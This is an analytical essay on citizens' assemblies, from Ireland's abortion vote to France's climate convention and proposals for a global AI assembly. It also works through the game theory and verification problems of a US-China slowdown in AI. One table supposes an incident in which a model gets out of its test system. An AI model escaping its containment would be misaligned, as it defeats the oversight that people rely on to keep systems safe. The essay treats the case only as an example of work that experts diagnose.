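Organisers usually write to thousands of households picked at random, and most people ignore the letter. From those who volunteer, a second lottery selects about 100 people whose mix of ages, sexes, regions and social classes matches the census. Selection by lottery is called sortition. Some members drop out later, which can unbalance a small group. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose substitutes for them.

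According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), members of a citizens' assembly meet for five to thirty days, spread over weeks or months. They start with briefing material from an independent advisory group, then question experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue. They can also ask for witnesses the advisers didn't invite. They then discuss the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators before voting. The small groups matter because a round in which everyone speaks for three minutes takes about five hours with 99 people, but only 24 minutes at a table of eight.

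Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members and a chairperson. According to Carnegie UK's *Citizens’ Assembly of Ireland* (2026), it met over twelve weekends, five of them on abortion, and streamed its proceedings live. Its report then went to a parliamentary committee, which advised the government.

### What 100 people can represent

The table shows what chance alone does to a random sample, assuming that everyone invited takes part.

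| | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error when opinion is evenly split | ±10 points | ±3 points |
| Average number of members from a 5% minority | 5 | 50 |
| Chance that a 1% minority has no member at all | 37% | 0.004% |
| Chance that most members oppose a view held by 55% of the public | About 13% | Under 0.1% |

An assembly of 100 is therefore a poor guide to public opinion on a close question. Requiring a large majority reduces the risk of recommending a minority view. If 99 members need a two-thirds majority to recommend anything, a view held by only 45% of the public would reach that threshold by chance about once in 90,000 assemblies. But a view held by 55% would reach it only about 1% of the time, so the assembly would usually recommend nothing.

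Volunteering causes a bias that a larger sample doesn't remove. Suppose half the public is worried about AI and worried people are twice as likely to accept the invitation. Two thirds of the volunteers will be worried, and a sample of 1,000 will tend to be closer to that wrong figure than a sample of 100. Matching the group to the census on age and region won't fix this unless worry is closely tied to those traits. Organisers can also ask volunteers for their opinion and balance the group on that, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 with concern about climate change.

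Assembly members' views also stop being independent once they meet. A misleading expert could sway all of them, and the margin of error would not reflect this. Running two separate assemblies with different experts would be a good check. A poll of 1,000 people still measures current public opinion better, but an assembly gives some idea of what people might think if they had time to study the question.

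The lottery used to choose members can go wrong. A recruiter for the Irish assembly filled seven places through personal contacts, which came to light in 2018. Those members attended a weekend of votes on how to run referendums, and some of the votes were close enough that seven people could have changed the result. The assembly had voted on abortion before that weekend.

### Ireland's referendums

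Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum. The Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, which combined citizens with politicians, recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. On abortion, OECD's *The Irish Citizens’ Assembly* reports that 64% of the later Citizens' Assembly's members voted to allow it without restriction as to reasons, and that 66.4% of voters agreed in May 2018 to let parliament legislate. The parliamentary committee had wanted to delete the old abortion clause without replacing it, but the bill followed the assembly's proposal to replace it, according to Hansard Society's *Bridging representative and direct democracy*.

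The match between 64% and 66% doesn't show that the assembly changed public opinion, because most of its members favoured more liberal abortion law from the start, and most voters probably did too. In *What happens after a citizens assembly* (politicalreform.ie, 2018), David Farrell, who led the research on the assembly, reviewed what happened to the other recommendations. Eight of the Convention's ten topics had seen at least some progress. The government had rejected the proposals on economic and social rights and done nothing visible about women in politics. Farrell concedes that there was some cherry-picking. A reader replied that the assemblies merely gave political cover for referendums that junior coalition partners already wanted.

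Assemblies may partly serve as cover for politicians, but cover can be useful when politicians are afraid of an issue. The assembly also gave voters a worked-out proposal. Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, thinks the lack of one helps to explain why two later referendums failed. The Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality made 45 recommendations, including a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government weakened this to a promise to "strive to support" care within families, and didn't say what would change in practice. According to *"No" in referendums on gender equality*, 73.9% of voters rejected the amendment on care in March 2024, and 67.7% rejected another that widened the definition of the family. All but one of the parties in parliament had supported both, according to International IDEA's *Irish voters reject constitutional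 changes* (2024).

The result shows that holding an assembly first doesn't guarantee public support for whatever the government later puts to a vote. We can't tell from it whether voters would have accepted the assembly's own wording on care.

### France's climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron set up the Citizens' Convention on Climate after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members had to find ways to cut France's emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". The convention met in seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and cost €6.7 million. Its members adopted 149 proposals and rejected one to cut the working week from 35 hours to 28.

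Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filters" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators, except for three that he could veto. He committed himself to 146, according to IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*. Counts of how many became law differ by source.

| Count | Adopted as proposed | Changed or partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What went wrong with the French climate convention* | 10% | 37% | 53% |
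| Carbone 4's *Climate law analysis* | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The top row is an early count, based on the government's bill and executive orders, while Averchenkova and her co-authors looked at the longer term. All three counts show that France adopted at most a fifth of the proposals unchanged. They differ mostly on when a weakened measure still counts. For example, the members wanted a tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kilograms, and the government eventually taxed those above 1,800.

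Averchenkova and colleagues find that the government preferred incentives to regulations and responded more to detailed recommendations. They also credit the convention with putting some new ideas on the political agenda. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) treats the episode as a warning about a state that promised more than it could deliver. Berghmans (2024) points out that the government did filter the proposals in practice, and that it was arguably right to. An elected parliament can't give up its right to amend a law because a president made a promise. Macron would have done better to promise a public answer to each proposal, which he could have delivered.

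### When AI companies asked the public

AI companies have run some large public consultations, but none gave the public control over the pace of AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's suggestions, and Anthropic trained a model on the principles that won broad support. Hélène Landemore, a Yale theorist who favours assemblies chosen by lottery, reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. But when Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, a small internal team had written it with help from Claude and a few outside experts.

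OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for gathering public opinion. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

Meta's exercises were closer to real deliberation. In 2022, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to have nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discuss bullying in virtual reality in small online groups. In 2023 and 2024 it held two more Community Forums, with over 1,000 people each, on subjects such as how open chatbots should be with their users. These forums are good evidence that people in many countries can deliberate online at the same time, but Meta never turned them into a permanent institution.

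Public authorities have since held assemblies on AI too, but on narrower questions. In 2026, residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. New America gives the number of residents as 40, while Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, gives it as 29. The county council recognised their work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*).

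### Landemore's three tiers

In August 2026 Landemore proposed something far larger, a constitution for AI written by the world's public. She would prefer to start with assemblies in as many countries as possible, but fears there may not be time. Her plan therefore has three tiers, with the fastest at the start:

- **Consultation by chatbot.** AI companies would use their own models to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, and what it should never do. This could produce a draft within months, with separate results for each region.
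- **Online deliberation.** People would discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
- **Assemblies.** Countries would hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

A chatbot consultation would at least give the world a draft if time ran out, but it would reach only people who use chatbots. Suppose a billion people answer and 60% want AI to go faster, while 40% of the other seven billion do. The consultation would show 60% support when the true figure was 42.5%. A properly random sample of 1,000 people would probably be within three points of the true figure. Landemore accepts that an unrepresentative draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later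 generations corrected them. Those corrections took more than a century in some countries, so they are a poor precedent for a plan designed for emergencies.

The models that summarise the answers could distort them further. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's and less varied. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which discuss the plan's effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might put those 200 in a vague category or omit them. He recommends showing participants how the system classified their comments and letting them object. At little cost, people could also read a random 500 of the comments, which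 would contain about ten of the 200, and check whether the summary mentions the problem.

Facilitation has similar problems. DemocracyNext warns against AI moderators that decide who speaks and enforce time limits regardless of context or emotion. Human facilitators could supervise the AI moderators, though that would make the online deliberation slower and more expensive.

Dependence on the companies is harder to fix. A company that profits from speed would be asking people whether it should slow down, and the American polls show that small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. Weinberg adds that a company can change or withdraw its platform at any time. At a minimum, an independent public body would have to write the questions and hold the raw answers, and the companies would only deliver the questions. Landemore wants the United Nations to keep the companies from owning the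 process, but under her plan the companies would start it.

National assemblies avoid most of these problems and aren't very expensive. If 190 countries each spent as much as France did, the total would be about €1.3 billion, or roughly 0.2% of what the five largest cloud companies are expected to invest in 2026. Some groundwork exists. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, described plans for a permanent global assembly, backed by Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu among others, to take up AI in early 2026. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

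The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. The United Nations adopted the declaration in 1948, and the two treaties that made most of it binding law took effect in 1976. She also suggests that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to chips. But the United States and its companies control much of that research and most of the chips, and they are the ones an agreement would most need to restrain. On its own, the plan could show governments what people want from AI, but it couldn't make any company slow down. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang give a global assembly a different role, as a witness that rival powers could all believe.

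### What to ask an assembly

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) divides AI governance into four tasks and argues that assemblies suit only some of them.

| Task | Who should do it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Say what society values and how much risk it accepts | Assembly | How much delay is a safer model worth? |
| Work out what went wrong in an incident | Experts | How did a model get out of its test system? |
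| Respond to an emergency | Officials, within limits an assembly helped to set earlier | Should a data centre shut down tonight? |
| Judge afterwards whether officials acted properly | Assembly | Was the shutdown justified? |

Experts should diagnose incidents because the work is urgent and technical, and because telling 100 people how a dangerous system failed could be dangerous. An assembly can't meet overnight in an emergency, but it could recommend in advance that officials be allowed to close a data centre for up to three days without a court order, if they publish their reasons within a month. Officials could then act within the hour, and a later assembly could judge whether they had followed the rule.

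The division is less clear than the table suggests, because how much risk people accept depends on what they expect to gain from it. An assembly that heard only from optimists about growth would accept more risk than one that heard only from Jones, whose cautious assumptions imply that extra wealth would benefit people little.

### A question about growth

In June 2026 James Geoghegan, a member of the Irish parliament, called for an assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That remit is very wide. Ireland's experience suggests that a single question with concrete options works better than a list of 45 recommendations. The question also shouldn't ask for a growth rate, because no government can set one. It could instead be:

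*For the next five years, how fast should this country let AI companies develop models more capable than today's?*

| Option | What it would mean | Evidence members would need |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as the companies choose | Ordinary laws on liability and fraud still apply | How often companies have kept their safety promises, and what harm a court could compensate |
| As fast as safety tests allow | Independent inspectors must approve each more capable model | What the tests can detect, how long they take, and who pays the inspectors |
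| Not at all until parliament votes to resume | Companies can still sell and improve the uses of today's models | Which cures and income a pause would delay, what safety researchers would do with the time, and whether rivals would carry on |

For every option, assembly members would need forecasts of incomes, jobs and the chance of catastrophe, each from an expert who would have to defend it to someone who disagrees. Averages would mislead them, because hardly anyone predicts growth midway between the lowest and highest forecasts. Members would also need to know who would receive the gains.

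Participants should rank the options rather than pick one, so that organisers can publish how each would do against each of the others. It would also help to ask them how large a cut in the risk of catastrophe would justify a year's delay. Suppose the median answer is half a percentage point. By that standard, a year's pause would be justified if safety researchers later estimated that it would cut the risk by two points, but not if they estimated a tenth of a point. Parliament could keep using the answer as the estimates changed. The experts who made the estimates would still have a lot of power, so parliament would need several independent estimates.

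### Who sets the agenda

Whoever writes an assembly's question can rule out an answer before the members meet. If the government left out the option of a pause, for instance, the assembly's members might recommend safety tests only because that was the strictest option offered. Berghmans makes a similar point about the French convention, where organisers shaped what members discussed by splitting them into five groups by theme.

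Assemblies can have some control over their own agenda. Ireland's Convention added two topics to the eight the government gave it. The government carried out most of the Convention's proposals on one, parliamentary reform, and rejected those on the other, economic and social rights. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) proposes an AI tool that would let all citizens help set an assembly's agenda. A simpler safeguard would be to have supporters and opponents of faster AI agree on the wording of the question and each choose half of the witnesses.

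### Too slow for AI

Ireland's assembly first met in October 2016, and the abortion referendum followed 19 months later. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubled every six months, it would grow about ninefold in that time, and the evidence members heard would be badly out of date by the vote. Governments can also take far longer to respond. A parliamentary committee considering the report of Ireland's 2024 assembly on drug use backed decriminalisation only in June 2026 (Hosford, 2026, *Oireachtas committee backs decriminalisation of drugs for personal use*).

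A permanent body would be quicker, because it wouldn't need a new lottery and new briefings for every question. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* mentions that Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has a council chosen by lottery that contributes to regional policy. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an advocate's essay, proposes several juries that work in parallel on safety, the economy and rights, and can reconvene quickly. Another jury would settle conflicts between them. Existing assemblies could take on AI questions too. About 65 people in Brussels's standing climate assembly are spending autumn 2026 on digital technology, according to *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026).

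Permanent members would also be easier to lobby. AI companies have enough money to find and befriend 100 people, so members should serve short terms and declare any gifts or job offers.

### When governments ignore the answer

The Irish government may not adopt the drugs committee's proposals. The Irish Times' *Government unlikely to pursue drug decriminalisation proposals* (2026) reports that senior figures in Fianna Fáil, a governing party, don't intend to pursue them. Governments have the least reason to follow an assembly's advice when it is expensive or unpopular, and a pause in AI development could be both.

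Making recommendations binding would solve this, but it would create a problem of legitimacy, because the public doesn't elect the members and can't vote them out. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if an assembly changes its mind after weeks of study, everyone else is asked to obey conclusions they haven't had the chance to reach themselves. If 64% of Americans still thought AI was moving too fast and an assembly of 100 opposed any limits, most people would have no obvious reason to accept its decision.

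A government could instead commit to a procedure. Before the assembly met, parliament could pass a law requiring ministers to respond to each recommendation within three months, with reasons, and parliament to vote on the main one within six. Weinberg suggests that independent auditors use AI to trace what happens to each recommendation and publish the results. For a decision as large as a long pause, the law could require a referendum on the assembly's exact wording. The government could still campaign against the proposal, but it couldn't weaken it before the vote.

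## Slowing down among rivals

Even if an assembly recommended a pause and parliament enacted it, the pause would bind companies in only one country. Many people therefore think a country's public can choose slower growth only if rival countries don't race ahead.

President Trump gave this reason in September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to "keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails, but said that "negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't happen. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wanted some safety measures, provided that America didn't "lose our edge in the global competition". Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) reports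 that Trump described the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American plan to contain China.

People who want to slow down often accept part of this objection. Amodei warns that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers" (essay reprinted in full in Gibson (2026), *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argues for shared rules in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026). Tang thinks voluntary pledges aren't enough, because whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead.

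### When restraint pays

Suppose two countries each choose whether to pace AI or race. The table shows what one of them gets.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country paces | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival paces with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A country that is 60% sure its rival will pace should still race, although both countries would do better if both paced.

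Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag to a hare, so a hunter leaves only if they expect someone else to leave.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p* on average, which is more than the 4*p* from pacing for any value of *p*. Both countries race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it, because a country would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace.

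In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational only if each country expects the other to hold back. If each expects the other to race, racing is rational too. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint depends on each side being confident enough that the other is also constrained, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes as a substitute for trust.

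### Two races at once

Landemore and Tang think AI companies and governments are in two stag hunts, one inside the other. American companies race one another, and the United States races China. Companies can use the race with China to excuse their own by arguing that binding rules would let China win.

The race between companies is harder to stop through trust alone because it has more participants. Suppose six companies face the payoffs in the table, and one defector is enough to spoil the slowdown. Pacing then makes sense for a company only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that all five rivals will pace too. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 92% likely to pace. Leicht and Singer (2026) raise the same problem in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, and Leicht notes that not all of the leading companies support a slowdown.

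A government can stop companies from racing each other by making it illegal, but no authority can do that to the United States and China. If the two countries agreed to slow down, companies could no longer use competition with China as an excuse to race. They would still compete for customers and investors, so Congress would probably have to act as well.

### Whether it really is a stag hunt

Whether rival governments will slow down depends heavily on how dangerous each thinks AI is. Suppose a country that races alone wins a prize worth 6, unless its AI causes a catastrophe worth 0. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% values racing alone at 5.4 and faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which it does better by racing whatever its rival does. A government that puts the chance at 50% values racing alone at 3 and faces a stag hunt, in which it does better by slowing down if its rival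 does too. If these two governments are rivals, the first will race, so the second should race too.

Counting a catastrophe as 0 treats human extinction as no worse than losing the race. If a catastrophe counts as −10 instead, racing alone is worth less than pacing together once the chance of catastrophe is above 12.5%. Tang quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who believed that could easily see the race as a stag hunt, but Trump, who says these dangers won't happen, has little reason to see it that way.

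Beijing has also rejected a slowdown, and its foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering". Singer thinks this may change if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Good evidence of danger could therefore build support for an agreement and also change what governments think they would gain by racing.

The payoffs may also be unequal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If pacing together were worth 4 to the United States but only 1 to China, China would rather race and get 2. Salib thinks the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The threat could work by making racing worth less than 1 to China. A deal that let China catch up could also work, by making pacing worth more than 2, but American politicians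 would probably find it much harder to accept.

### What verification can do

Verification helps in both games. Suppose a country has a probability *q* of catching a cheating rival early enough to join the race before the rival's lead matters, in which case both get 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 5 − 3*q* on average. When *q* is above one third, this is less than the 4 from pacing together, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The country that keeps its word also gets 2*q* on average, instead of nothing, when its rival cheats.

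The table shows how likely the rival must be to pace before pacing is the better choice.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | If racing alone is worth 3 | If racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | Racing is always better |
| 25% | 55% | Racing is always better |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |

Two countries that deeply distrust each other could still slow down if verification were good enough. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which could end a slowdown that both countries were honoring.

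It isn't clear how good verification could be. Singer calls the science "nascent". Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, where they think states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But the companies have to agree on what pacing means before anyone can check compliance. Leicht mentions limits on models' capabilities, on the use of computing power, and on how companies divide resources between selling current models and developing new ones.

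An agreement to slow AI would be harder to verify than the first nuclear arms control agreements. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Satellite images can also reveal a large data centre, but they don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to check the building or its records, and each government would worry that they were stealing secrets.

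### An assembly as witness

Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires both verification and a witness every side believes. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit can't fill this role, because the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they use. The essay therefore proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

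An assembly has no army and can't fine anyone, but rival countries can deter each other from cheating. In the table above, cheating doesn't benefit a country because the other country joins the race once it finds out. The assembly therefore only has to be believed when it reports cheating.

A witness may struggle to be believed, however, and can't reassure a government that doesn't want reassurance. In March 2003, international inspectors reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and the United States invaded within two weeks. An assembly of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to world population would have about 170 Chinese members and only 40 Americans. Washington might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, and Beijing might suspect that American companies had influenced the others.

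The members also couldn't see for themselves whether a data centre had broken the rules, so they would be vouching for the inspectors. Landemore and Tang's idea seems most useful if the assembly chooses the inspectors and sets the thresholds, which would take both jobs away from the companies. The inspectors would still have to raise the alarm themselves, because an assembly that met over several months would be too slow. Neither job matters unless governments let the inspectors in, and an assembly can't force them to.

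Tang's favourite precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Tang credits with forcing companies to replace refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, after voluntary promises had achieved little. But the treaty also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and its members later paid poorer countries to switch. Companies could also buy substitutes that cooled just as well, whereas a country that gave up the most capable AI might have no substitute for it in military use.

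### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They signed nothing on AI at their May meeting in Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

The second summit, in Washington in September, produced slightly more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides agreed to create a channel for AI safety. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, describes a weaker result, saying they would continue a dialogue and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. The American trade representative said there were "no specific new AI developments".

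At the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI needed "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work.

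None of these agreements limits how fast either country improves its models. A country could put a human in charge of every weapon and still train AI as fast as possible. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

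The contacts fit the more modest aim of making the race safer. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries can do this without trusting each other or slowing down. A channel for reporting incidents could make the race safer. It could also help with pacing later, if each side told the other about dangerous behaviour it had seen in its own models. But the channel would depend on governments choosing to report embarrassing failures, so it would be a weak way to catch cheating.

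### How long one country could hold back

Some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If American companies stopped improving their models and Moonshot kept its pace, Moonshot would catch up in about three months and be about nine months ahead after a year.

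By that measure, Anthropic's six-week delay was half as long as the gap, and the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research is four to eight times as long as the gap. One country therefore probably couldn't hold back long enough by itself.

The gap is only a rough guide, though. American companies may have much better models that they haven't released, and Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Followers also learn from leaders by copying their methods or training on their models' answers. If Chinese companies progressed half as fast without a leader to follow, they would need six months to close a three-month gap. Limits on chip exports could slow them further, but would also make a proposal for pacing look more like an attempt to contain China.

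A short gap also weakens Trump's argument, because a country that is only three months ahead has gained little. But if AI capabilities began to double every month, even that lead would be large, and each country would be much more tempted to race. The two countries may therefore find it easier to agree on a pace before AI improves that quickly.

### Competing in growth

A race in AI capabilities differs from competition in economic growth. Military power is relative, so one country's gain can be another's loss. But if China's economy grows by 8% a year, Americans don't become poorer, and they may sell more to China.

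A country could limit its most capable models and still try to grow faster than its rivals by putting existing ones to use. Tang suggests something similar in a Japanese television interview, SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), which compares AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. Tang wants tools that people know to be safe, such as translation, to keep accelerating. In Tang's view, those tools should get the computing power that companies would have spent on systems less understood than rockets.

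This would slow growth only a little at first, because many firms barely use the models they already have. The lost growth could become large if better models eventually allowed much faster growth. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 2%, the first is more than twice as large after ten years. It could then spend twice as much on its army at the same tax rate. A country could accept that disadvantage more easily for a few years than for decades, so a long slowdown would still need its rivals to take part.

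Growth from existing models could also make an agreement to limit new ones harder to enforce. Suppose a country has 100 data centres and promises to use only ten of them for training. If it switched ten more from serving customers to training, it could double its training capacity within days, with no change visible from outside. Inspectors would therefore need access to the data centres that serve customers as well as those used for training.
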